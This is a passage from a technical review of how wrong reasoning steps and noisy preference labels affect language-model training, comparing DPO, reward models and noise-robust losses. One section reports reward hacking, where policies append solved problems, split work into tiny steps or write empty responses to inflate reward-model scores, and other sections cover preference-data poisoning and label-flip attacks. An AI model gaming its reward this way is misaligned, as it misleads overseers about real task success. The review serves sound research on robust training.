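After training, the student had a higher error rate than both its teacher (17.3%) and the student before training (30.6%). If training had only made the student more like its teacher, its error rate would have fallen towards the teacher's.

Results with a weaker teacher are further evidence that copying alone doesn't explain the student's errors. When Qwen3-14B wrote the training traces, the student's error rate rose to 41.1%, less than it did with the stronger teacher, DeepSeek. If the student had only copied errors, it should have made more of them with Qwen3-14B, whose own traces had an error rate of 31.5% on 500 of the test questions, well above DeepSeek's rate on the full test.

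Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without having the expert's knowledge. An expert's explanation names mechanisms, associations and reasons for ruling out other diagnoses. A student that writes this way has to make the same kinds of specific claims, and it gets many wrong. If so, larger students should have less trouble, and the increases were smaller for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But the researchers say they haven't established the full cause. They don't report searching the training traces for the student's false claims, which would show how many errors were copied.

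Answers could improve at the same time because the student mostly had to choose better among options it was already giving. The majority vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option was the runner-up before training.

#### Where the effect stopped or reversed

The researchers repeated the audit with other students and subjects. The first three rows below give majority-vote accuracy and the others give accuracy on a single attempt:

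| Student and test | Answers right | Steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 74.7% → 84.4% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA, weaker teacher | 74.7% → 78.8% | 30.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 78.9% → 86.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medicine) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
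| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (medicine) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

On ARC-Challenge the step-error rate hardly changed. The student already answered most of the questions correctly, and the explanations are short and closely tied to the answers, so they leave less room for false claims.

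On GSM8K the rate rose, but here copying could explain most of the increase, because the teacher's rate of 8.8% was higher than the untrained student's. The trained student's rate was higher still, but the judge left 13.5% of the student's steps unrated. If all of those were correct, the student's rate would be 9.8%, only one percentage point above the teacher's.

Mistral-7B is the only case where the steps improved. It began with many wrong answers and wrong steps, so it had more to gain from any competent teacher. Its new step error rate lies between its old rate and the teacher's, as expected if it copied the teacher. The improvement is uncertain, though, because the judge left 14.9% of its steps unrated after training and almost none before. If all of those steps were wrong, its error rate would be 56.7%, the same as before training.

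### Why answers and steps tell different stories

The studies that found wrong steps nearly harmless measured final answers. Li, Cao and colleagues did not check whether students trained on random digits wrote more false sums, so their results don't show that the students' steps stayed sound. Wherever researchers also checked the steps, they found cases where the steps got worse while the answers stayed as accurate or improved.

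The two scores move together more closely when the answer relies more on the steps. A student can answer a four-option medical question correctly even after making several false claims about diseases it then rules out. In GSM8K, a false number usually carries through to the answer, so bad steps are more likely to reduce answer accuracy. This may be why traces with few valid steps lowered GSM8K scores, while completely wrong traces sometimes did not lower reading-comprehension scores.

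The students in these experiments trained on deliberately altered steps, traces selected by their answers, or everything the teacher wrote. None trained on traces approved by an inaccurate step scorer, and the errors that get past a real scorer could be easier or harder to learn than the ones in these experiments. The medical results also suggest that filtering has a limit, because removing every wrong step from the teacher's traces would not remove errors that the student makes by itself.

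### Errors kept as context

A wrong step can also be useful in training if the model learns what to do after it. Training the model to imitate "12 + 5 = 18. No, that's 17" teaches it to make the mistake as well as correct it. Keeping the false sum in the prefix but masking it from the loss, as Slinko and colleagues did with harmful steps, teaches only the correction.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tried it with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini wrote a single flawed opening step for competition problems. Some openings had a calculation error, such as a flipped sign, and others misapplied a rule. Qwen3-4B then had to continue from the opening, and earned a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. It trained on 500 problems, and the researchers tested it on 100 others:

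| Training | Problems with a flawed opening | Ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 31% |
| Sound problems only | 19% | 41% |
| Openings with calculation errors | 21% | 37% |
| Openings with reasoning errors | 23% | 38% |
| A mixture of sound and flawed openings | 24% | 41% |

The model trained on the mixture did as well on ordinary problems as the one trained without flawed openings, and it solved five more of the problems that began with an error. That is encouraging, but each score has a standard error of about four points, and the researchers acknowledge that the advantage could be due to chance. They also measured only final answers, so the model may sometimes have ignored the flawed opening instead of correcting it.

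Keeping an error out of the loss doesn't stop it from influencing the steps that follow. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher take over at different points in 85 wrong student solutions to problems the teacher could usually solve. As the student's part grew longer, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

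Yet 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher pointed out in these solutions were real, even where the teacher seldom recovered from them. A teacher's continuation after a faulty prefix may carry the same error forward, so it needs checking before a student imitates it.

Training on artificial errors may also prepare a model poorly for correcting real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction in Language Models*, a 2025 study of multiplication and Sudoku, reports that training on errors inserted by a program did not get models to correct the errors they made themselves. Amjith and colleagues used flawed openings from GPT-4o-mini in both training and testing, so their scores don't show whether Qwen3-4B became better at correcting its own mistakes.

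## Does leaving out the reward model make label errors worse?

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect label errors to do more harm without a separate reward model, which is that DPO lacks that model's smoothing effect and so overfits noisy labels. Some evidence supports this when the errors are random. But when a labeller keeps making the same mistake, a reward model learns it too, and reinforcement learning can then make the mistake more common than it was in the data.

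### One wrong label on each route

Suppose a labeller wrongly prefers "12 + 5 = 18" to "12 + 5 = 17". Step-DPO trains the policy directly on this label, which raises the odds of 18 after Maya's first step. If a reward model is trained first, the label is used only to train that model. The reward model has probably learned from many other additions, most of them labelled correctly, so it may still score 17 above 18. If it does, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards 17 despite the wrong label.

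The developer can also test the reward model on a few hundred hand-labelled steps before any policy trains on its scores. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that a reward model, though noisy, can score any number of new candidates. If the policy starts writing "4 × 3 = 14" halfway through training, the reward model can penalize it, whereas a fixed set of pairs may not include that mistake.

These strengths become weaknesses when the same labeling error keeps recurring. Suppose the labels come from rollouts, and the model that completes the solutions nearly always repairs totals that are one too high. Most of these totals are then labeled correct, so there are too few accurate labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The reward model learns to score such totals as correct in every new problem the policy attempts. Testing it on held-out rollout labels won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain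 the same mistake.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify reward-model errors that are not in the labels. Suppose a policy adds a meaningless line to one solution in 10,000, and the reward model scores those solutions 1.0 instead of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy for that reward multiplies the odds of the extra line by $\exp(0.5/0.05)$, or about 22,000, and writes it in 69% of its solutions. A dataset of 10,000 traces would contain the line about once, so training with a direct loss would be unlikely to favour it.

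| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| First model to learn the wrong label | The reward model | The policy |
| Check before the policy trains | Test the reward model on hand-labelled steps | Read the pairs or traces |
| Isolated error | Other labels may outvote it before the policy trains | Other labels may outvote it within the policy |
| Repeated error | Affects the score of every new attempt | Acts through each copy in the data |
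| Behaviour missing from the data | Can earn a high score by mistake | Gets no score, but can shift through shared weights |

### How separate are the two routes?

DPO also pools labels, because the same weights produce all of the policy's steps. Its implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio from the DPO formula, can rank pairs that were not in the training data. Researchers test this by counting how many held-out pairs it ranks correctly. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), this accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% when the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels. When developers run this test, the policy has already learned the errors, but they can still discard it.

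Many direct methods use a reward model at an earlier stage. Mohsin and colleagues took their labels for Step-DPO from a PRM, and Xu and colleagues used PRM scores to weight the steps. The PRM can smooth out isolated errors before the policy trains. Its repeated errors become part of the dataset, but training can't lead the policy to exploit new ones because the PRM never scores the policy's outputs during training.

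The choice of direct loss matters too. *PRO-Step* compares three losses on the same process-supervised data. DPO averaged 34.5% exact matches with the reference answers, while KTO, which learns from separate right-or-wrong labels instead of pairs, averaged 28.0%. Imitating only the preferred steps scored between the two. A difference between a direct method and a reward-model method could therefore come from the loss, even if both train on equally noisy labels.

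### What the theory predicts

With unlimited data and models that can represent any preference, DPO and training with an explicit reward model lead to the same policy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random flips distort the explicit reward and DPO's implicit reward in the same way. For example, at a flip rate of 20% and with $\beta$ at 0.4, the best policy under either method multiplies the odds of a clearly better step by about 32.

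*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that even without corrupted labels, whether DPO or the reward-model route does better depends on what the policy and the reward model can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best behaviour, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO. If the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well.

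A reward model may also need fewer labels because its task is simpler. It scores a finished response, while a DPO policy has to learn what each token implies for the rest of the response. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks as $d/n$. For 50 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. But the reward model's rate requires an estimator that takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee for one that takes less is weaker than DPO's when data is plentiful. The advantage may also be smaller for step pairs, since a step has fewer tokens than a whole response.

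#### When some labels are wrong

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) compare the two routes under corrupted labels in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the policy is a softmax over a similar sum. Both routes then become the same logistic regression problem, which is to predict the winner of a pair from the difference between the two responses' features.

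An adversary may inspect the data and change up to a share $\alpha$ of the labels. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the average reward that the trained policy loses is at most:

$$\sqrt{d\,\kappa}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right)$$

As before, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of pairs. $\gamma$ gets smaller as the possible rewards get more extreme, and $\kappa$ is larger when the data covers the relevant responses poorly.

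The first term doesn't contain $n$, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. If the labels instead flip at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$, a corrected loss removes the first term, and the second term grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. *Provably Robust DPO* has the same factor. At a flip rate of 40%, the factor is 5, so the same guarantee requires 25 times as many pairs. Repeated rollout errors are more like the adversary's changes than like random flips, and the adversary's term appears on both routes.

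The routes differ in $\kappa$. For the reward-model route, the data has to cover only the reference policy and the good policy used as the comparison. For DPO, it has to cover every policy the model can represent, which often makes $\kappa$ much larger.

However, the reward-model route gets this advantage from *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises against a single reward model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Zhou and colleagues trained models only with DPO and a corrected version of it, so their experiments don't test this advantage.

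#### When an attacker chooses the pairs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) reaches a result that favours DPO. It calculates how many preference pairs an attacker must add to steer training to a target policy, either with DPO or with a reward model, again assuming linear rewards and softmax policies. The farther the target is from the reference policy, the more pairs the attack on DPO takes relative to the attack on the reward-model route.

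This result depends on an extra penalty that keeps DPO's weights near those of the reference model. The ordinary DPO loss has no such penalty. The lower bound on the number of pairs becomes meaningless without the penalty or when the clean dataset is large, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary Step-DPO would resist a consistent labelling error.

### Both routes on the same flipped labels

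Wang and colleagues also trained reward models and DPO policies on the same preference data, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The labels compared whole responses, either dialogue or summaries. To test a reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model. GPT-5 then judged how often the result beat the starting model's default output. Each cell gives the win rates at the three flip rates:

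| Model and task | Best of 20, chosen by the reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% / 78.3% / 69.7% | 85.4% / 80.4% / 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% / 76.4% / 69.1% | 72.2% / 64.6% / 56.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% / 55.5% / 43.9% | 75.4% / 68.2% / 58.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% / 76.2% / 63.3% | 73.9% / 65.4% / 54.5% |

On average, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the reward model's win rate by 4.4 points and DPO's by 7.1. Flipping 40% lowered them by 14.5 and 17.1 points. This modestly supports the view that random label errors harm a reward model less than DPO. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-1.7B on dialogue, where DPO's win rate fell less and the outputs selected with the reward model were worse than the default output.

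The experiment only partly tests the reward-model route. Picking from 20 responses does not change the policy's weights and gives it little opportunity to exploit the reward model, so reinforcement learning could have given quite different results.

Reward models may tolerate random label flips because their predictions become less certain. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and found that reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so a model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would be only slightly better than chance, at 55%. But the predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, so the flips mostly made the predictions uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Probabilities nearer 50% mean smaller reward gaps, which push the policy away from the reference model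 less strongly.

DPO likewise shifts less when a comparison has conflicting labels, but it can keep fitting a wrong label that no other label contradicts. A reward model trained for many epochs could also memorize individual labels, because its loss has the same form. Part of any difference between the routes may therefore come from how long each model trains.

Other recent experiments confirm that DPO is sensitive to wrong labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO trained with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, and with 30% flipped it won 34.5%. *CompassDPO* (2026) also reports high sensitivity to random flips. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depended on the example, as it does for step labels, and DPO was among the most sensitive methods. These studies compared DPO mainly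 with modified direct losses and didn't test training with a reward model, so they don't show that adding one would have helped.

No known experiment compares training with and without a process reward model (PRM) on the same wrong step labels. Pooling many labels works best against random flips. Errors in labels estimated from rollouts tend to repeat across similar problems, so a PRM would probably protect a policy from them less than results with random flips suggest.

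### When the policy exploits the reward model

The main risk of using a reward model is that the policy learns to earn high scores without solving problems. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), policies trained on scores from two kinds of step-level reward model earned rapidly rising rewards while their accuracy fell and their output became repetitive.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes two ways policies did this. Some appended unrelated problems they had already solved, and reached the maximum training reward within 50 to 100 updates. Others split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of steps marked correct. In Maya's problem, such a policy might add the notebook's price one dollar at a time, so that a single false step would count for less. The PRM also missed most errors in the long solutions this produced.

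It isn't clear how much reward exploitation comes from wrong labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on step labels and with one trained without them. With the labelled PRM, the policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. With the other PRM, exploitation began much later, and the policy eventually wrote a single step and stopped. Exploitation may have begun earlier with the labelled PRM because it had overfitted to patterns in its labels, but the difference in training method could also explain the result.

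The reinforcement learning algorithm can also contribute. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the rewards of successive steps led a policy to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Better labels alone might not prevent this. During training, a policy's solutions can also become very different from those the PRM learned to score. Liu and colleagues report that reward models often become less reliable when the difficulty or format of the solutions changes.

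But exploitation is not inevitable. In *ScalePRM*, a policy trained with a process-aware reward did better on every benchmark than one trained with rewards based on the true answers. A good enough PRM can therefore be worth the risk, especially if the developer tracks accuracy on problems with known answers and stops training when that accuracy falls.

*Beyond Correctness* comes closest to separating the effect of scoring errors from the effect of exploitation, because it used the same PRM in two ways. Filtering solutions with the PRM's scores raised average accuracy, while adding the scores to the reward lowered it. Both versions used reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test Step-DPO or distillation. But it suggests that an imperfect PRM does more harm when the policy is trained to maximize its scores than when the scores are only used to select data.

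Direct methods lose some of this protection when they also search for high scores, by keeping only the top-scoring traces from a large sample or by building new pairs from the current policy each round.

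## Which corrections work against wrong step labels?

Several changes to the DPO loss reduce the harm from randomly flipped labels, but researchers have tested nearly all of them on whole responses rather than individual steps. These corrections need either a known error rate or a policy that already tends to disagree with the wrong labels. Step-level training often has neither, because label errors vary with the problem and can come from the policy's own rollouts. Changes to the data can add outside evidence about which steps are right, but they take expert time or discard training examples, often from the hardest problems.

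### Softer labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. It mixes the loss for the recorded pair with a small share of the loss for the swapped pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(s_w,s_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(s_l,s_w)$$

For a pair that appears only once, conservative DPO adds a stopping point that ordinary DPO lacks. It stops once training has multiplied the odds of the step labeled as preferred by $((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{1/\beta}$, which is 243 when $\varepsilon$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 0.4. A reversed pair still moves the model the wrong way until the odds reach that limit.

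If the same comparison comes up often with conflicting labels, the softening adds to the real noise. With 20% of the labels flipped and $\varepsilon$ set to 20%, the average loss equals that of ordinary DPO with 32% flipped. The optimum then raises the better step's odds about 6.6-fold, compared with 32-fold without softening.

### A loss that cancels random flips

*Provably Robust DPO* subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

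$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(s_w,s_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(s_l,s_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let $a$ be the ordinary loss with the true label and $b$ the loss with the reversed one. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. When it is wrong, $a$ and $b$ trade places in the formula. The average is therefore:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}]&=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,[(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b]+\varepsilon\,[(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a]}{1-2\varepsilon}\\
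&=\frac{[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]\,a}{1-2\varepsilon}\\
&=a
\end{aligned}$$

The terms in $b$ cancel, which leaves the loss that clean labels would have given.

This holds only on average. Compared with ordinary DPO, the correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair, including the reversed ones. When $\varepsilon$ is 20%, it adds one third, so a reversed pair keeps pulling the model the wrong way even after the model has fitted that pair. If each comparison has just one label, the method relies on correct pairs from similar problems to outweigh that pull.

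In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Its reviews averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99.

The researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the rate. For ordinary chat data, they tried four rates and chose 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Robust DPO then improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Choosing the rate this way is risky for step labels because, if the held-out labels contain the same repeated errors as the training labels, the best-scoring rate may be the one that trains the model to reproduce those errors most closely.

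### One rate for easy and hard problems

Suppose half of the pairs come from easy problems, with 5% of the labels reversed, and half from hard ones, with 35% reversed. The average is 20%, and the developer uses that rate for every pair. If the true rate is $e$, the average robust loss is:

$$\frac{1-e-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,a+\frac{e-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,b$$

This gives $1.25a-0.25b$ on the easy problems and $0.75a+0.25b$ on the hard ones. The two average to $a$ over the whole dataset, but the correction is wrong for both halves. On hard problems, the model trains as if a quarter of the labels were still reversed. On easy problems, the correction is too strong, so training keeps increasing the preference margin long after the clean loss would have almost stopped doing so.

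With $\beta$ at 0.4, and assuming that one step is always truly better, the optimum multiplies the better step's odds as follows:

| Loss | Easy problems, 5% reversed | Hard problems, 35% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1,570 | 4.7 |
| Conservative DPO at 20% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Robust DPO at 20% | No limit | 15.6 |
| Robust DPO at each true rate | No limit | No limit |

Robust DPO set to the average error rate is still the better choice for the hard problems here. But if a labeller gets most pairs of some kind wrong, it does more harm on those pairs than no correction. Where 70% of the labels are reversed, correcting for a 20% error rate makes the model train as if 83% were reversed. The better step's odds then fall about 56-fold, compared with about eightfold without correction.

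### Estimating how reliable each pair is

Two methods replace the single rate with an estimate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair. Let $p_i=\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)$ be the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the recorded preference. Both methods fit the chance of seeing the recorded label, whether it is right or wrong:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big]$$

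They differ in how they obtain $\varepsilon_i$. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts it from features of the pair, such as the responses' lengths and their probabilities under the policy. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating this predictor and updating the policy.

RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimates a reliability $\eta$ for each annotator, so $\varepsilon_i=1-\eta$. It first calculates the probability that each label is right, given the policy's current view:

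$$w_i=\frac{p_i\,\eta}{p_i\,\eta+(1-p_i)(1-\eta)}$$

It then trains on the recorded order with weight $w_i$ and on the opposite order with weight $1-w_i$, and moves $\eta$ towards the annotator's average $w_i$.

Suppose the annotator is 90% reliable and a reversed pair prefers "12 + 5 = 18", which the policy rates 10% likely to be the better step. Then $w_i$ is 50%, and the pair's net pull falls from 0.9 under ordinary DPO to 0.4. A correct pair that the policy rates at 90% has a net pull of 0.09. The reversed pair therefore pulls as hard as four or five such correct pairs, instead of nine under ordinary DPO. It still pulls in the wrong direction, because the recorded order always keeps a small advantage when the weights are fresh and reliability is above one half.

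The calculation works only if the policy's ranking is more accurate than the label. If the policy already gives the false sum 90%, $w_i$ is 99%, so the method treats the wrong label as almost certainly correct. Labels from the policy's own rollouts could often share the errors in the policy's ranking, because the same weaknesses affect both.

#### Results with flips that depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* tests shares of flipped labels from 10% to 40%, using whole chat responses. In the table, accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that Llama-3.1-8B ranked correctly, followed by its win rate against the starting model:

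| Loss | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.9% / 62.9% | 65.0% / 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 75.2% / 64.5% | 65.7% / 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 74.0% / 59.8% | 64.0% / 55.9% |
| FA-DPO | 78.8% / 65.1% | 78.9% / 68.5% |

Robust DPO's advantage disappeared once label flips depended on the pair, as the worked example suggests. FA-DPO did much better, but the test favored it because labels were flipped using a simple formula based on the kinds of features FA-DPO uses. In these runs, however, FA-DPO had access only to the length features. A version for steps could use the problem's difficulty and the step's position, which affect the error rate, but real errors may not follow such a regular pattern.

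#### Results with ordinary labels

Cao and colleagues' main tests used existing chat data without adding flipped labels. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat responses, RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%, while Robust DPO scored 28.1%. RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 40.8% to 44.1%. The Mistral gain depended heavily on the reliability assumed at the start. It was seven points at 0.9, but only two to three at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99.

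These datasets did not identify annotators, so RE-PO used a single reliability value for all the labels. On a dataset with 227 known annotators, RE-PO improved Mistral by 3.0 points and Llama by 4.4. Cao and colleagues didn't test it, but a developer with step labels could treat the labels on easy and hard problems as coming from two different annotators, so that RE-PO estimates a separate error rate for each.

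### When neither step is better

Many step pairs contain two right steps or two wrong ones, and reversing the label on such a pair doesn't help. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each pair three weights, for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. It sets them by comparing the pair's DPO margin $\beta\Delta$ with the recent average over other pairs. A high margin favours the recorded order, a low one favours the reverse, and one near the average favours a tie. The tie loss discourages a large margin in either direction.

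To test this, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs in a chat dataset with pairs of responses that had equal quality scores. With none replaced, PLC-DPO won 58.3% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data. With 30% replaced, it won 68.5%, while RE-PO won 51.6%.

The method still detects ties poorly. In a model trained on the original data, the average tie weight was 0.094 for the equal-quality pairs and 0.084 for the others. In a separate test on ordinary data, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the option to reverse a label lowered it to 51.6%.

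Cho and colleagues also flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels. At 30%, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO beat one trained with DPO on clean labels in 61.9% of comparisons. That test had only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's scores on it had a standard deviation of 7 points across repeated training runs on clean data. With 20% flipped, a flipped pair got a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

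Reversing labels is riskier for steps than this result may suggest, because the method cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that contradicts the policy. On hard problems, where the policy is often wrong, those correct labels are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Corrections can also do harm when the labels are already good. In Cho and colleagues' tests, ROPO, a method that combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering, won 25.9% of comparisons against DPO on one clean dataset and 69.3% when 30% of that dataset's labels were flipped. PLC-DPO won 50.0% with the clean labels and 72.3% with the flipped ones. It took no longer to train than DPO.

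### Learning the weights

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to choose the weight of each preference pair. The method makes a trial update to the policy with the current weights. It then translates some prompts into Chinese and back into English, and checks whether the updated policy still ranks the responses in the same order. The weighting network learns weights that make these rankings more consistent.

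They tested Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with random flips. The figures below are wins minus losses against DPO trained on the same labels, in percentage points:

| Task and method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, conservative DPO | −22 | −24 | −15 |
| Summaries, robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +41 |
| Summaries, learned weights | +48 | +53 | +50 |
| Dialogue, conservative DPO | −21 | −21 | −9 |
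| Dialogue, robust DPO | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dialogue, learned weights | +45 | +61 | +24 |

On the summaries with 20% of pairs flipped, the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished them. A fixed rule that weighted each pair by the policy's agreement with the label did about as well in two of the six settings. The extra computation includes the translations, the trial update and two further evaluations of the training loss for each batch.

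A policy that consistently prefers 18 to 17 would pass the consistency check, because rewording Maya's question doesn't correct the sum. Qu and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights to fit a separate set of pairs with clean labels, and this version performed about as well overall. It looks more promising for step labels, because hand-checked steps can contradict an error that the policy and the labeller share.

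### Defending against deliberate flips

A labeller that keeps making the same mistake resembles an attacker more than random noise. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who can reverse up to $K$ of $N$ labels. They assume a simplified policy, a softmax over a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by a fixed amount, $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features.

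The size of that change is the pair's impact score, which the developer can calculate before training without knowing which labels are wrong. One defence, Trim-K, drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. Another, Soft-Trim-K, gives high-scoring pairs less weight. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the clean one by at most:

$$\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

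The first part limits the bias from dropping pairs, which is present even if all the labels are correct. The second part limits the effect of flipped labels in the remaining pairs.

The guaranteed bound for Trim-K is never lower than the bound for ordinary DPO. Without any defence, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, and the Trim-K bound already includes that sum. Trimming can still help in practice, because dropping pairs may cause less bias than the bound allows. Yang and colleagues found hard trimming most useful when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

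The experiments used three general preference datasets. Step labellers tend to make mistakes on subtle steps, where the two candidates may have similar features and therefore low impact scores. Trimming would then keep those pairs and discard clearer ones.

### The closest test on reasoning data

None of these studies of noisy labels trained a model on step pairs. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Marco-o1 v2*, where they applied conservative DPO to reasoning that branches like a tree. One model wrote the reasoning and another checked it. When an answer was wrong, the search could return to an earlier point and try again. Each preference pair consisted of a branch with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, and the two shared as short a beginning as possible.

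These are answer labels, so correct steps in the failed branch count as dispreferred, and a repaired mistake in the successful branch counts as preferred. Yin and colleagues also masked the branches' shared beginning so that its tokens add nothing to the loss. But an identical beginning already cancels out in the DPO loss, so in principle the mask should barely change the effect of a wrong label.

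The paper used conservative DPO along with other methods, including choosing shorter solutions for the preference data and adding an imitation loss. It reports that accuracy improved, mainly because fewer solutions repeated themselves without reaching an answer. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that conservative DPO corrects wrong labels.

### Keeping labels that two labellers agree on

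Rollouts and language-model judges make different mistakes, so a developer can keep only the labels on which they agree. The Qwen team kept about 40% of its solutions when it filtered this way. If the two labellers are wrong on 20% and 15% of steps and their errors are independent, about 4% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

The average again hides differences between problems. Suppose a step passes if one of eight rollouts succeeds, and the judge approves 97% of right steps but also 40% of wrong steps in easy problems and 85% in hard ones. The other rates in this example are also assumptions:

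| Step | Success rate of each rollout | Labels kept | Kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, easy problem | 90% | 97% | Almost none |
| Wrong, easy problem | 60% | 40% | Almost all |
| Right, hard problem | 5% | 35% | 6% |
| Wrong, hard problem | 1% | 20% | 32% |

On easy problems, the rollouts almost always mark the wrong step as right, so when the two labellers agree on it, they have almost always both marked it as right. The filter removes many of these wrong labels but can't correct any. It also discards about two-thirds of the right steps from hard problems.

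Evidence that agreement improves a trained policy is limited. Agreement among three models helped in the small-model maze experiments. *Athena*'s student also improved slightly with a scorer trained on agreement-filtered labels, but *Athena* did not train a student with an unfiltered scorer for comparison. The Qwen team's filter and *SCAN*'s relabelling were tested only on reward models, not on policies trained directly on the labels.

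### Dropping uncertain pairs

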